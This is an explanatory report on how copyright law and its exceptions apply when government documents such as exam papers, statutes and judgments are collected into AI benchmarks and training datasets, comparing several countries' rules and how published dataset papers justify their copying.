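# Copyright exceptions as the legal basis for building AI datasets from government documents

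## What happens to a government document when it goes into an AI dataset?

Governments publish laws, court judgments, official reports, gazettes, school textbooks and past exam papers, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) collect these documents into datasets. An evaluation dataset, or benchmark, is a fixed set of questions or documents that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. A training dataset is text from which a model learns its parameters, the numbers (also called weights) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Exam papers are well suited to benchmarks because many come with official answers and a known difficulty, and because they exist in languages that have few other tests.

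Many public-sector documents are under copyright, and the state is often the owner. Anyone who copies one needs either the owner's permission or a legal rule that makes permission unnecessary. Dataset builders frequently rely on copyright exceptions for purposes such as criticism, teaching or research. Whether an exception applies depends on what they do with the document. Taking a document from a ministry's website and using it to train a model involves several acts that copyright law treats separately.

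### What copyright covers

In most countries, copyright arises automatically when someone creates an original work. Protection does not require registration or a © sign, according to *Creative Expression* (2023), a guide from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. An exam paper without a copyright notice may therefore still be under copyright.

Free access does not put a document in the public domain. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) points out that "publicly available" may mean only that something is on the internet. Its example is the Pile, a training dataset that combined Wikipedia text, which often carries a licence for reuse, with 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. A ministry that posts its own past exam papers has at least chosen to put them online, but letting people read or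 practise on them does not obviously give anyone permission to republish them.

Copyright protects expression but not facts or ideas. Anyone may write an exam question about the fact that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The ministry's wording of that question is expression, and so are the wrong answers that an examiner devised to catch careless candidates. Countries require different levels of originality, and very short phrases usually fall below them, so a five-word question might not be protected on its own. A whole paper is more likely to be protected. Copying a substantial part of a protected work can also infringe copyright.

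A copyright owner has several distinct rights, and WIPO describes the four that matter most here. Reproduction means making copies. Adaptation means making a new version, such as a translation. Distribution means transferring copies to the public. Making available means putting a work where people can access it at a time and place they choose, such as on a website. Countries divide these rights differently, and some treat making available as part of distribution. Most countries also give authors moral rights, including the right to have their name on the work.

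### One exam paper, six steps

The six steps below show what can happen to a past exam paper that an education ministry has posted as a PDF. Pramodya, Nelki and colleagues (2025) followed the first five with Sri Lankan school exams in *SinhalaMMLU*, and a later user might add the sixth.

| Step | What people do with the paper | Right it may touch | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading | Save the PDF | Reproduction | Builder |
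| Text extraction | Turn the pages into machine-readable text | Reproduction | Builder |
| Editing | Cut the text into question-and-answer records | Reproduction, sometimes adaptation | Builder |
| Publication | Upload the records to a hosting site, which stores and displays them | Making available or distribution, and reproduction | Builder and host |
| Testing | Put the questions to a model and score its answers | Reproduction | Builder or later user, and any company that runs the model for them |
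| Training | Adjust a model's parameters on the text | Reproduction, perhaps adaptation | Usually a later user |

Downloading a government document makes a copy. Reading it in a browser also makes one, in the computer's memory, but many countries have an exception for temporary copies of that kind. These exceptions do not cover a file that the dataset builder keeps. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's analysis, deleting the file afterwards does not undo the copying. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) explains that under American law, a copy is the disk or other object that stores the dataset, not the dataset in the abstract. Each transfer to a new machine therefore produces a new copy.

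If the PDF is a scan, the builder next runs optical character recognition, software that turns pictures of letters into text. This keeps the wording the same but creates another copy in a different format, and the U.S. Copyright Office counts conversion between formats as reproduction.

Editing is harder to classify. The builder splits the paper into records, each with a question, the answer options, the correct answer and metadata such as subject and year. If the wording is unchanged, this is mostly further reproduction. Translating the questions is adaptation, and rephrasing a question or adding a fourth option to one that had three may be as well. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that developers who abridge, rewrite, reorganise or augment works may implicate the adaptation right, which American law calls the right to prepare derivative works. WIPO warns that the line between reproduction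 and adaptation varies from country to country and can be unclear even within one.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) argues that, in US law, a training dataset is probably a compilation and not a derivative work of anything in it, because a compilation holds its contents in substantially unmodified form. The same reasoning seems to fit a benchmark of verbatim exam questions. Being a compilation does not excuse the copying, since a compilation consists of copies, but it helps to show what belongs to the builder: at most the selection and arrangement of the material and the annotation layer, meaning the labels, metadata and new questions that the builder wrote. The text copied from the ministry's documents still belongs to the ministry.

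When builders clean the documents, they strip out headers and footers because a model gains little from them, and this may also remove the ministry's name or a copyright line. Many countries restrict the removal of such information, whether or not they allow the copying itself.

Publication gives outsiders access to the builder's copy for the first time. In most countries, a person who uploads a protected work without permission infringes the making-available right unless an exception applies. The company hosting the dataset may also display and copy the work. Hugging Face, whose site hosts AI models and datasets, shows the contents of each dataset in a table with 100 rows per page, according to its *Data Studio* documentation. Its software also converts the first 5 gigabytes of a dataset into Parquet, a file format for large tables. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset viewer documentation*,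 the software publishes the converted files of public datasets. A few thousand exam questions take up far less than 5 gigabytes, so visitors can normally obtain the entire set in a version made by Hugging Face's software.

Hosts and builders face different legal risks. Many countries give hosts a "safe harbour", which is immunity from liability for what users upload, on conditions such as removing material after the owner complains. Some laws also require that the host does not select or modify the content, and whether automatic conversion counts as modification depends on national law. The immunity does not cover the builder who uploaded the file. A notice to the host may be the quickest remedy for a ministry that objects.

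### Testing and training

To test a model, a researcher downloads the records, puts the questions to the model and compares its answers with the key. The download is a reproduction. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* interprets US law to mean that using a question as a prompt is also a reproduction. If a company runs the model on its own servers, its system may store the prompt and so make another copy. Testing does not change the model's parameters. It produces a score, which is a fact about the model and contains none of the examiner's wording, but a research article that prints sample questions reproduces them for readers.

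To train a model, the developer copies the dataset again, this time to fast storage. Software then feeds the text to the model in batches. Each batch is a temporary copy, which may or may not last long enough to count as a copy under copyright law. After each batch, the software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to improve its predictions.

A trained model can retain some of the document's text. The U.S. Copyright Office reasons that if a model produces an exam question word for word that wasn't in the prompt, the question must exist in some form in the model's weights. There is then a strong argument that anyone who copies the weights also reproduces the question, even if they had no part in the training. How much models memorise is disputed. Removing duplicates from the training text may reduce memorisation, which is relevant to past exam papers because revision websites repost them.

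Music publishers told the Office that a model is a derivative work, or adaptation, of its training material. A technology trade group replied that a model does not represent any protected part of the originals to its users. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit of the licences attached to AI datasets, treats the status of a trained model as unclear.

Evaluation and training use text differently, but the same file can serve for both. The term "evaluation dataset" describes what the builder intended. Once the records are on a public site, anyone can train on them. This can happen without a deliberate choice, because developers draw much of their training text from automated web crawls, and some also use material that their customers type in. Researchers dislike this because a model that has already seen the answers gets an inflated score. It also creates a copyright problem, because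 an argument based on testing does not describe what the later developer did.

### Whose law applies

Copyright is territorial, meaning each country's law governs acts done there. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, had 179 parties when WIPO published its guide. It obliges each party to protect works that originate in the others, but it sets minimum standards rather than a single worldwide law.

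Suppose a builder in Sri Lanka prepares the exam dataset, a company in the United States hosts it and a laboratory in Japan trains a model on it. An exception in Sri Lanka's statute may excuse the builder's copying in Sri Lanka, but it does not cover the laboratory's copying in Japan, which needs a basis in Japanese law. The upload is the hardest act to assign to a country, since the builder, the server and the readers may all be in different countries. WIPO reports extensive discussion of how exceptions work when content crosses borders, and *The Data Provenance Initiative* says it is hard to determine which rules govern a project whose scraping, annotation, download, training and deployment happen in different places.

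Developers can also choose where to train their models, and they often choose places where copyright law is most flexible, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Mishcon de Reya observes that most models used in the UK were trained elsewhere, typically in the United States. Some respondents to the UK government's consultation wanted UK copyright law to apply to models trained overseas, but the government decided to keep monitoring the issue. A public-sector document can therefore be used to train a model under another country's rules, which its own legislature never considered.

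### Exceptions and licences

A copyright exception permits people to use a protected work without the owner's permission, sometimes in return for payment. National legislators decide which exceptions to enact and how far each one reaches. Four terms recur in arguments about datasets:

- Fair use is an open-ended exception, found in US law and some other laws. A court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.
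- Fair dealing, found in the UK, India, Canada and Australia among others, covers only the purposes that the statute lists, and the use must also be fair.
- A text-and-data-mining exception permits copying for the computational analysis of works, often on conditions such as a non-commercial research purpose.
- A licence is permission from the owner for stated uses. An open licence lets anyone reuse and share a work for any purpose, at most with conditions such as attribution; a non-commercial licence withholds permission for commercial use.

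When a dataset builder relies on a copyright exception, legislation allows the use without a licence from the ministry that owns the copyright. The builder therefore has no permission from the ministry to pass on to others.

An exception that covers one step in building a dataset may not cover the next, because many exceptions apply to only some of the owner's rights. *Copyright in Generative Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example from the European Union, where an exception lets researchers reproduce works for mining but does not by itself let them make the resulting dataset available, even though scientists commonly share source material so that others can repeat their experiments. German law also allows researchers to share such a dataset with a limited circle of collaborators and with individual outsiders who check the quality of the research, but it does not allow them to upload it for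 anyone in the world to download.

The purpose of copying can also change as a document passes from one user to another. A university group that copies exam papers for non-commercial research may be covered by an exception for such research. A company that downloads the group's file to train a commercial product makes its own copies for its own purpose, and the group's exception does not extend to them. Fair use is flexible, but it still has to be judged for each particular use. A good fair use case for testing a model on an exam paper doesn't settle whether the dataset's builder may publish the paper or a developer may train on it.

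## Are government documents protected by copyright?

Dataset builders don't need an exception to copy a document that has no copyright. If a statute is in the public domain, anyone can download, edit and publish it, or train a commercial model on it, without relying on a research exception or fair use. Builders should therefore check whether a document is protected before choosing an exception. Protection depends on the country and the type of document, and a single page can contain both protected and unprotected text.

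Article 2(4) of the Berne Convention lets each member country decide whether to protect "official texts of a legislative, administrative and legal nature" and official translations of them. This freedom covers only official texts, so a school textbook written by a ministry is still an ordinary literary work that other member countries normally have to protect. A country may give its own documents less protection, because the Convention's minimum standards apply to works from abroad. The United States can therefore deny copyright in everything its federal employees write for their jobs and still comply with the treaty.

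### The United States

Under section 105 of the US Copyright Act, copyright is "not available for any work of the United States Government" (vLex, *17 U.S.C. § 105 Subject Matter of Copyright*, 2023). The public has an obvious interest in being able to reproduce statutes, court opinions and commission reports, as the law professor Gorman explains in *Government Works*. The Act defines a government work as one that a federal officer or employee prepared as part of their official duties, so health surveys and repair manuals qualify too. The rule also covers unpublished works, according to the House committee's 1976 notes on the bill, reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Title 17 Copyrights*. Training datasets such as KL3M and the Common Pile draw on federal documents because of this rule.

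A document with a federal agency's name on the cover may still be copyrighted. The definition of a government work covers works by officers and employees but not by contractors. A consultancy or university that writes a report for an agency may own the copyright, depending on the contract, and section 105 lets the government hold copyrights that others transfer to it. In December 2019, Congress also added a small exception for military education, which gives faculty members at certain institutions the copyright in literary works they write for scholarly presses and journals. Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020) lists 12 institutions, and the later text from PolicyRisk lists 15, with additions that include the National Intelligence University and the Merchant Marine Academy.

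Section 105 denies protection only "under this title", meaning American copyright law. The House committee saw no reason for the US government to give up protection in other countries. Someone building a dataset in London or Delhi therefore cannot assume that a federal report is free of copyright there.

The section does not apply to the fifty states either. Their laws and judgments are free of copyright under the government edicts doctrine, which American courts developed in the nineteenth century. The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Georgia et al. v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc.* (2020).

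Georgia has one official code, which prints each statute with annotations that summarise court decisions and opinions of the state's attorney general and list related articles. The legal publisher LexisNexis drafted the annotations for the Code Revision Commission, a state body made up mostly of legislators, under a contract that gave any copyright to the state. LexisNexis had to put the bare statutes online for free, but it sold the annotated code for $412. Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that promotes public access to legal materials, posted the whole annotated code online. The Commission sued, claiming copyright in the annotations but not in the statutes. It won in the trial court but lost on appeal, and the Supreme Court ruled against it five to four.

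Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, relied on the word "author" in the Copyright Act. The Court had held in 1888 that judges are not the authors of what they write as judges, because nobody can own the law. Roberts reasoned that legislators also make law, so they cannot be the authors of what they produce as legislators. A work therefore has no copyright if a judge or legislator created it as part of their judicial or legislative duties. This rule applied to the Commission because it functioned as an arm of the legislature. LexisNexis's drafting did not change the result, since American law treats the party that commissions a "work made for hire" as its author.

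Georgia argued that the doctrine should cover only texts with the force of law. Roberts answered that under the Court's precedents, dissenting opinions and headnotes written by judges were already not protected by copyright, even though they aren't binding. He added that a citizen who reads only the free online code would find several statutes with no hint that Georgia's highest court has held important parts of them unconstitutional. In his view, fair use would not have solved the problem, because it depends heavily on the facts and often cannot be decided without a trial.

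Justice Thomas, in dissent, thought the majority had extended the doctrine to a new context and that Congress should decide whether to change the law. He pointed out that 22 other states, two territories and the District of Columbia had similar arrangements for their annotated codes. Justice Ginsburg, who also dissented, stressed that the annotations mostly summarised other material and did not claim to be authoritative.

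The majority's test depends on who wrote a document, so, as Roberts noted, states may still claim copyright in the great majority of their expressive works, including those of their universities, libraries and tourism offices. The case did not concern regulations from executive agencies, but under its manual, which the Court discussed, the Copyright Office refuses to register administrative rulings, just as it refuses to register statutes and judgments. An exam paper from a state education department is different because its writers were not making or interpreting law.

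### Countries where the state keeps copyright

In the United Kingdom, the government owns copyright even in legislation. Section 163 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives the Crown copyright in works that its officers or servants make in the course of their duties. It can last 125 years from the end of the year in which they made the work, or 50 years from commercial publication if that happens within the first 75. Acts of Parliament have a separate term of 50 years from the end of the year of royal assent, so an Act of 2020 stays under copyright until the end of 2070. The National Archives also treats judgments as Crown copyright, although these provisions do not mention them and it is arguable whether a judge is an officer or servant of the Crown.

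Crown copyright does not cover the whole public sector. Local councils, universities and examination boards own the copyright in their documents, as other employers do. The British government usually licenses Crown material for reuse but keeps the copyright.

India defines government works more broadly. Section 2(k) of its Copyright Act 1957, in the version that WIPO reproduces, covers any work "made or published by or under the direction or control of" the government, a legislature or a court. The government is the first owner unless an agreement provides otherwise, and copyright lasts for 60 years after the year of first publication. The same term applies to works of public undertakings, which include government companies and bodies established by statute. A state examination board created by statute can therefore own its exam papers on much the same terms as a ministry, and a paper it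 published in 1990 is under copyright until the end of 2050.

### Countries that exclude official texts

As the Berne Convention allows, section 8(b) of Sri Lanka's *Intellectual Property Act, No. 36 of 2003* denies protection to "any official text of a legislative, administrative or legal nature" and to official translations of such texts. According to LankaLaw's *e-Law Library*, a Sri Lankan legal website, this covers legislation and all judgments, reported or not. A private publisher's English translation of a Sinhala statute can still have its own copyright, because section 7 protects original translations. Parliament amended the Act in 2018, 2021 and 2022, so dataset builders should cite the consolidated text.

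The Act does not define "official text" or "administrative", so it is unclear whether the exclusion covers some government documents. A ministry circular on how schools should register pupils is plainly administrative. A ministry's study of the fishing industry is official, but it does not regulate or decide anything. The section can be read to include the study, but the words on either side of "administrative", "legislative" and "legal", suggest that it covers only documents through which the state governs.

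Section 5 of Germany's Copyright Act exempts two categories of official works from copyright, to different degrees. Laws, regulations, official decrees and notices, court decisions and officially written headnotes have no copyright. Other official works are also free to use if an authority published them in the official interest for general information, but users must name the source and may not alter the text. German courts read this second category narrowly. The ban on alteration is a difficulty for dataset builders, who may have to shorten documents or rewrite parts of them as questions.

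### Permission to republish

Some countries keep copyright in official documents but let anyone reproduce them. India does this in section 52(1)(q) of the Act that WIPO reproduces, which covers four types of document:

- Matter from an official gazette, except Acts of a legislature.
- Acts, if the publisher includes "any commentary thereon or any other original matter".
- Reports of committees, commissions and similar bodies that the government appointed, once they have been laid before the legislature, unless the government prohibits reproduction.
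- Judgments and orders, unless the court or tribunal prohibits reproduction.

This provision is much more useful to a dataset builder than a research exception. It applies regardless of purpose, so a company has the same right as a university. It also covers publication, which the Act defines to include communicating a work to the public, such as by putting a file online. Each later user can rely on the same permission for copying in India.

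Section 52(1)(q) of the Indian Act allows Acts to be reproduced only with commentary or other "original matter". An annotated benchmark plausibly meets this condition because it adds new questions and explanations, but a collection of unaltered Acts does not. The section mentions only reproduction and publication, and the Indian Act treats translation as a separate right. Another provision allows some translations of Acts and rules into Indian languages, but translating a commission's report into Tamil needs a different legal basis.

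Bangladesh once had a similar permission. Section 72(17) of the Government of Bangladesh's *The Copyright Act, 2000 Translation in English* covered gazette matter other than Acts of Parliament, as well as reports of government-appointed committees, unless prohibited. The Copyright Act 2023 replaced that statute on 18 September 2023, according to Wikimedia Commons' *Copyright rules by territory/Bangladesh*. According to The Daily Star, any use outside the old Act's list of exceptions was an infringement, while the new provisions are built on a three-step test, which allows exceptions only in special cases that neither conflict with the work's normal exploitation nor unreasonably prejudice the author. Government works still have copyright under the 2023 Act, according to Chambers' practitioner guide *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*. Anyone building a new dataset therefore cannot cite section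 72(17) and needs a provision in the 2023 Act, which the country's Copyright Office publishes in Bengali.

TIDE, a benchmark about rules that change over time, illustrates the problem. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) built it from 644 Bangladeshi customs documents dated 1969 to 2025: 609 regulatory orders, 20 general orders, 12 sets of rules and 3 Acts of Parliament. The old permission would have covered any that had appeared in the gazette except the three Acts, which are the most authoritative texts in the collection and would have needed another legal basis.

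### Five documents compared

The table shows how these rules apply to documents that a country's own authorities produced. It does not cover third-party material, whose copyright belongs to someone else.

| Document | United States | United Kingdom | India | Sri Lanka | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Free | Crown copyright for 50 years | State copyright, but anyone may republish it with original matter | Free | Free |
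| Judgment | Free | Treated as Crown copyright | State copyright, but anyone may republish it unless the court objects | Free | Free |
| Ministry report | Free if federal employees wrote it; a state may own its reports | Crown copyright | State copyright, with permission to republish some reports | Free only if it counts as administrative | Free, without alterations, if published officially to inform the public |
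| State textbook | A state may own it | Crown copyright if civil servants wrote it | State copyright | Probably protected | Probably protected |
| Exam paper | A state may own it | Usually belongs to an examination board | State or board copyright | Unsettled, probably protected | Probably protected |

Section 105 does not apply to the works of foreign governments, so a Sri Lankan ministry's textbook is treated like any other foreign work when a company copies it in California. Foreign laws are less likely to be protected, since the US Copyright Office's manual extends its refusal to register government edicts to those of foreign governments.

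Statutes and judgments raise the fewest copyright problems because, in most legal systems, people are meant to be able to read and repeat the law. Reports require more checking. In the United States, a dataset builder has to find out who wrote the report; in India, whether the government laid it before the legislature; and in Germany, why the authority published it. The document or its publication record may contain the answer.

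Textbooks and exam papers are harder to classify because the reasons for keeping the law free of copyright do not apply to them. A textbook is not legally binding, and American state employees who write one are not acting as judges or legislators. India's section 52(1)(q), which lets anyone republish certain government documents, does not cover textbooks, and it would be hard to classify them as administrative texts in Sri Lanka. Ownership can also be difficult to trace because ministries may commission chapters from teachers or buy a finished book from a publisher.

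The case for treating an exam paper as an administrative text is somewhat stronger. A public authority issues it, candidates must follow its instructions, and the results can determine who gets a university place. If section 8(b) covered exam papers, SinhalaMMLU, the benchmark of Sri Lankan school exam questions, would need no exception for copying them in Sri Lanka. But the administrative act is holding the examination and certifying the results, and a question about photosynthesis does not direct or decide anything. If everything a department issued as part of its work were administrative, the exclusion would also cover textbooks and tourist brochures, and the words "legislative, administrative or legal" would place almost no limit on it.

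The narrower reading therefore seems more likely to be right. Exam questions also contain expression that copyright ordinarily protects, and an English court held in 1916 that exam papers are original literary works. Under Sri Lanka's 2003 Act, the first owner of a work is normally the employer or the person who commissioned it. For a collective work, which several people create at an organisation's direction for publication under its name, protection lasts 70 years from publication. If a 1990 exam paper is a collective work, it is protected until the end of 2060. The expiry of copyright will rarely help benchmark builders, who usually want papers that match the current syllabus.

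### Third-party material

A government document can be free of copyright while a poem, photograph or map inside it remains protected, because a government can give up only the rights it has. US law defines a government work by who prepared it, so a photograph that an agency licensed for a report does not become a federal work when the agency prints it. Sri Lankan law applies a similar principle to translations and collections in section 7(2), which protects them "without prejudice to any protection of a pre-existing work". The Berne Convention has an equivalent rule for anthologies.

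Legal documents contain less of this material, but a commercial publisher may add some, such as its own headnotes to a free judgment. In another 1888 case, which it discussed in its Georgia ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law reporter's copyright in headnotes and tables of contents he had written, because he had no authority to make law. India's Supreme Court similarly protected some of a private publisher's editorial additions to judgments in *Eastern Book Company v. D. B. Modak* (2007). A dataset builder who takes judgments from a court's own website avoids this problem. Technical standards are more difficult because private organisations write them, but legislation may then require people to follow them. German law expressly preserves copyright in a private standard if a law refers to it without reproducing its wording.

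Exam papers often include other people's work because examiners need passages for candidates to analyse. Section 52(1)(i) of India's copyright law, in the text from WIPO, allows anyone to reproduce a work "as part of the question to be answered in an examination". An examiner can therefore print a living poet's verses without permission. The rule permits copying for the examination but does not transfer the poet's copyright to the board, so a dataset builder with the board's written permission still needs a separate legal basis to republish the poem.

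An exam paper may credit a poem in small print on its last page. When software splits the paper into records, it puts the poem in a field with the questions, and the credit may be lost. A dataset builder can look for such passages and remove them before publication, but the comprehension questions are useless without them. Replacing a passage also requires writing new questions, which are then part of the annotation layer and not the government's exam.

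## How do dataset papers invoke copyright exceptions?

Dataset papers usually deal with copyright in a single paragraph near the end, under a heading such as "Ethical Considerations" or in an appendix on licences. The researchers typically describe the documents as publicly available, cite a law that permits copying for a purpose such as research, promise that the dataset serves only that purpose, and announce a licence.

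Of ten dataset papers from 2023 to 2026, seven invoke a copyright exception and three rely on something else. The ten are a small sample, so they do not show how common each approach is.

### A Sri Lankan statement and its likely model

SinhalaMMLU consists of 7,044 multiple-choice questions in 30 subjects from the Sri Lankan school curriculum. Pramodya and colleagues drew mainly on e-thaksalawa, the education ministry's free learning platform, which offers past papers, textbooks, video lessons and quizzes. They also used other educational websites that host the government's past papers and marking schemes. Four annotators spent two months copying questions from PDFs, which supplied more than 65% of the data. The researchers scraped the quizzes directly from the platform. They left out mathematics and any question with an image, and published the dataset on GitHub and Hugging Face.

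Pramodya and colleagues make their legal argument in four sentences. They say that the government published the material. They cite section 11 of Sri Lanka's 2003 Act and restate its rule that fair use for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research does not infringe copyright. They say that the dataset complies because it is solely for research and education, and they promise to release it under "an appropriate open license", which they do not name.

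Section 11 permits use for research only if the use is fair, and it lists factors for deciding what is fair. Pramodya and colleagues do not apply those factors, so their argument is incomplete. Some facts in their paper would help them. The ministry distributes the exam papers for free, and the questions are short, averaging 59 characters at the easiest level and 116 at the hardest. Other facts count against them, since they copied questions in full and put them online for anyone to download.

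They also do not discuss whether Sri Lankan law protects exam papers, which is likely but unsettled, or who owns the papers. Some come from provincial examinations, so the ministry may not hold the rights to all of them.

The statement closely resembles an earlier one from Indonesia. Koto, Aisyah and colleagues (2023) introduced IndoMMLU, a set of 14,981 questions from school and university entrance exams, in *Large Language Models Only Pass Primary School Exams in Indonesia*. Both statements first describe the dataset "used in our study" as coming from publicly available web resources, then continue with "In compliance with", the number and year of a national law, "specifically" and the provision. Koto and colleagues cite article 44 of Indonesia's law 28 of 2014. They summarize it as providing that it is not an infringement to use, copy or modify a work for education or research if the user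 fully cites the source.

The Sri Lankan wording looks copied from the Indonesian paper. Pramodya and colleagues cite that paper and repeat some of its experiments, such as comparing how models do on questions with and without negation. They also call their statute the "Sri Lankan Copyright Act Number 36 year 2003", although its title is the Intellectual Property Act, No. 36 of 2003. The mistaken title fits the Indonesian formula, in which a "Copyright Law" also has a "number" and a "year". This evidence is circumstantial, because neither group explains where its statement came from and both may have followed another template.

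The Indonesian and Sri Lankan laws differ, so the same formula may not suit both. The Indonesian article requires attribution and no harm to the owner's reasonable interests, though Koto and colleagues leave out the second condition. The Sri Lankan section requires the use to be fair. The seven teachers who collected the Indonesian questions recorded the web address of each source document, which would help with attribution if the published file kept those addresses. Koto and colleagues do not say who published the exams, so some may not be government documents.

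### Terms from other legal systems

Some dataset builders describe their use in terms from another country's law. Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *INDICPARAM*, a benchmark of 13,207 questions in 11 Indian languages and in a mixture of Sanskrit and English. The questions come from UGC-NET, a national exam that determines who is eligible for PhD admission and university teaching posts. The builders downloaded the question papers and answer keys for 2012 to 2018 from the exam's official website.

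In their appendix, Maheshwari and colleagues are more candid than most about the lack of permission. The National Testing Agency, a government body, releases the questions mainly to help candidates prepare and to publish results. They say its website has no explicit licence for redistribution and no statement prohibiting non-commercial research use. They consider their work a "transformative use" that the fair dealing provisions of India's Copyright Act 1957 permit for non-commercial research and education, but they do not cite a section.

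"Transformative" is a term from American fair use cases for a use that gives a work a new purpose or character. Indian fair dealing starts instead from a list of purposes. The changes Maheshwari and colleagues describe are selection, cleaning and conversion into a machine-readable format. They took great care to preserve the wording. A senior reviewer compared the questions with the original papers, and an audit of a 5% sample found a word error rate of 0.68%. A benchmark needs that accuracy, but text reproduced so closely is hard to describe as transformed. The argument therefore has to rest on the new purpose of testing models rather than candidates.

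*Pass or Fail?* (Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis, 2026) introduces two Greek benchmarks and cites both European and American copyright exceptions. Prot-Ex has 1,766 entries from entrance exams for Greece's Model and Experimental schools, and Pan-Ex has 1,540 from the national university entrance exams. The paper acknowledges that the original material still belongs to the education ministry, the schools' governing body and a federation of private tutors, which published the solutions to the Pan-Ex questions. It describes its own use of the material as non-commercial academic research that accords with European text-and-data-mining exceptions and "standard fair use principles".

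Kyriazi and colleagues do not name a directive, an article or a Greek statute. Their reference to fair use adds little, because EU law gives member states a closed list of exceptions and Greece has no general fair use rule. The text and data mining exceptions are more relevant but do not by themselves permit publication, and most of both benchmarks is on Hugging Face. The paper withholds 64 Prot-Ex and 222 Pan-Ex entries to keep some questions out of future training data, not for copyright reasons. It does not mention permission from the tutors' federation, whose solutions are third-party material.

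Similar statements appear in papers that use no government documents. *SHARE* (2026), which describes language models for the social sciences and humanities, relies on the European text and data mining exceptions for scientific research. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) presents a benchmark drawn from psychiatric textbooks and casebooks, many of them commercial, and justifies using them by the "principle of fair use". Its builders call the use transformative because they modified and restructured the material to evaluate AI systems.

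American dataset builders can cite fair use under their own law. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) cites it for Bar Exam QA, one of the paper's two datasets. Bar Exam QA tests whether software can find the legal passage that helps to answer a bar exam question. The published part has 1,195 old questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners. The Conference is a private non-profit, so its exams are not strictly public-sector documents, even though states use them to license lawyers.

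The table compares the seven papers that invoke an exception.

| Dataset or model | Country or region | Source | Provision cited | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SinhalaMMLU | Sri Lanka | School exams, mainly from the education ministry's platform | Section 11 of the 2003 Act | Research and education |
| IndoMMLU | Indonesia | School and university entrance exams from public websites | Article 44 of the 2014 law | Education and research |
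| IndicParam | India | National exam for PhD applicants and lecturers | Fair dealing under the 1957 Act, no section | Non-commercial research and education |
| Prot-Ex and Pan-Ex | Greece | School and university entrance exams, with some private solutions | European mining exceptions and fair use, no article | Non-commercial academic research |
| Bar Exam QA | United States | Old bar exam questions | Fair use, no section | Education in the public interest |
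| PsychiatryBench | Not specified | Psychiatric textbooks and casebooks | Fair use, no statute | Non-commercial research and education |
| SHARE | European Union | Research texts | Mining exceptions for scientific research, no article | Scientific research and education |

Only the Sri Lankan and Indonesian papers cite the provision they rely on by number, so readers can look it up, but neither paper applies it in any detail.

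### What each part of the statement does

Most statements begin with public availability, which has the least legal effect because free access is not permission to republish. *PsychiatryBench* uses the term very loosely, applying it to books such as *Stahl's Psychopharmacology* that are for sale to anyone.

Two papers do not treat public access to material as permission to use it. One, *RefineBench* (2025), describes a test of how well models can improve their own answers. Its law questions come from the State Bar of California, and its humanities questions come from the admissions offices of three South Korean universities. Anyone can read these questions on official websites, but the institutions state that they retain all copyrights. The researchers therefore wrote to each institution and obtained explicit permission to use the questions for research.

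Bayram (2026) does not invoke a copyright exception for *Turkish MMLU Pro* and calls the question of rights unresolved. The dataset takes 12,000 questions from an existing online collection, whose curator reported gathering the material from public sources, many of which gave no attribution. Bayram points out that this history does not establish permission to redistribute each question. The collection also carries two conflicting licence labels.

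Dataset builders tend to state what the dataset is for, but a copyright exception normally depends on why someone makes a particular copy. These purposes often match while a university group is collecting questions and testing models, but they can differ once the group publishes the dataset.

Several dataset builders name education alongside research, perhaps because statutes often list both. Research fits better, since even SinhalaMMLU and IndoMMLU, which contain school questions, use them to test models rather than to teach pupils. Calling a dataset educational because its contents came from schools confuses the purpose of the exam with the purpose of the copying.

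The promise of research use tries to keep later users within the stated purpose. Its strength varies a great deal:

- In *PsychiatryBench*, the builders describe the dataset as solely for non-commercial use and make users responsible for complying with local copyright law.
- Maheshwari and colleagues ask anyone with a commercial use in mind to contact the exam authority.
- *SHARE* puts its ban on commercial use into the licence for the models, partly in response to copyright concerns.
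- Zheng and colleagues give the answer options for the bar questions only to researchers who request access.

These measures may reduce the harm to an owner, which can matter when a court decides whether a use is fair, but they don't give the builder a right to publish. Users of the Turkish dataset need manual approval, and its planned terms forbid training on the questions. Bayram accepts that such terms are "access policies, not a resolution of these source-rights questions".

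A dataset's licence often allows uses that the paper rules out. Maheshwari and colleagues restrict IndicParam to non-commercial research in the main text, but in the appendix they release it under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use. Pramodya and colleagues similarly say their dataset is "solely" for research and education, but they promise an open licence, which would not limit reuse to those purposes.

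### Citing a law and applying it

Most of the seven papers name a legal rule without checking whether the dataset meets the rule's conditions. The Greek paper and *SHARE* state which exceptions they use but not why those exceptions apply. *PsychiatryBench* offers two reasons, transformation and non-commercial research, but does not consider the market for the textbooks. Maheshwari and colleagues go somewhat further by reporting the missing licence and explaining that they do not redistribute the original PDFs. However, the published records still contain the text of the questions, which weakens that last point.

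Zheng and colleagues give the most developed argument of the seven. They believe it is a transformative fair use to publish the old bar questions with explanatory passages their team selected from legal sources. They think releasing the answer options in full would also be fair use, for three reasons. The purpose is educational and in the public interest. Publication is unlikely to affect the market for the exams, because they are old and no longer sold. Much of the text is already in other collections, including the training questions that accompany MMLU, the English benchmark on which SinhalaMMLU and IndoMMLU are modelled.

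The market argument is the strongest because it relies on a checkable fact about these particular exams. The existence of earlier copies is weaker support. It may mean that one more copy does little further damage, but it does not show that the earlier copies were lawful. If each new dataset relied on the one before it, nobody would ever have to justify the copying. Zheng and colleagues say little about the nature of the work or the amount they took, although they reproduce whole questions.

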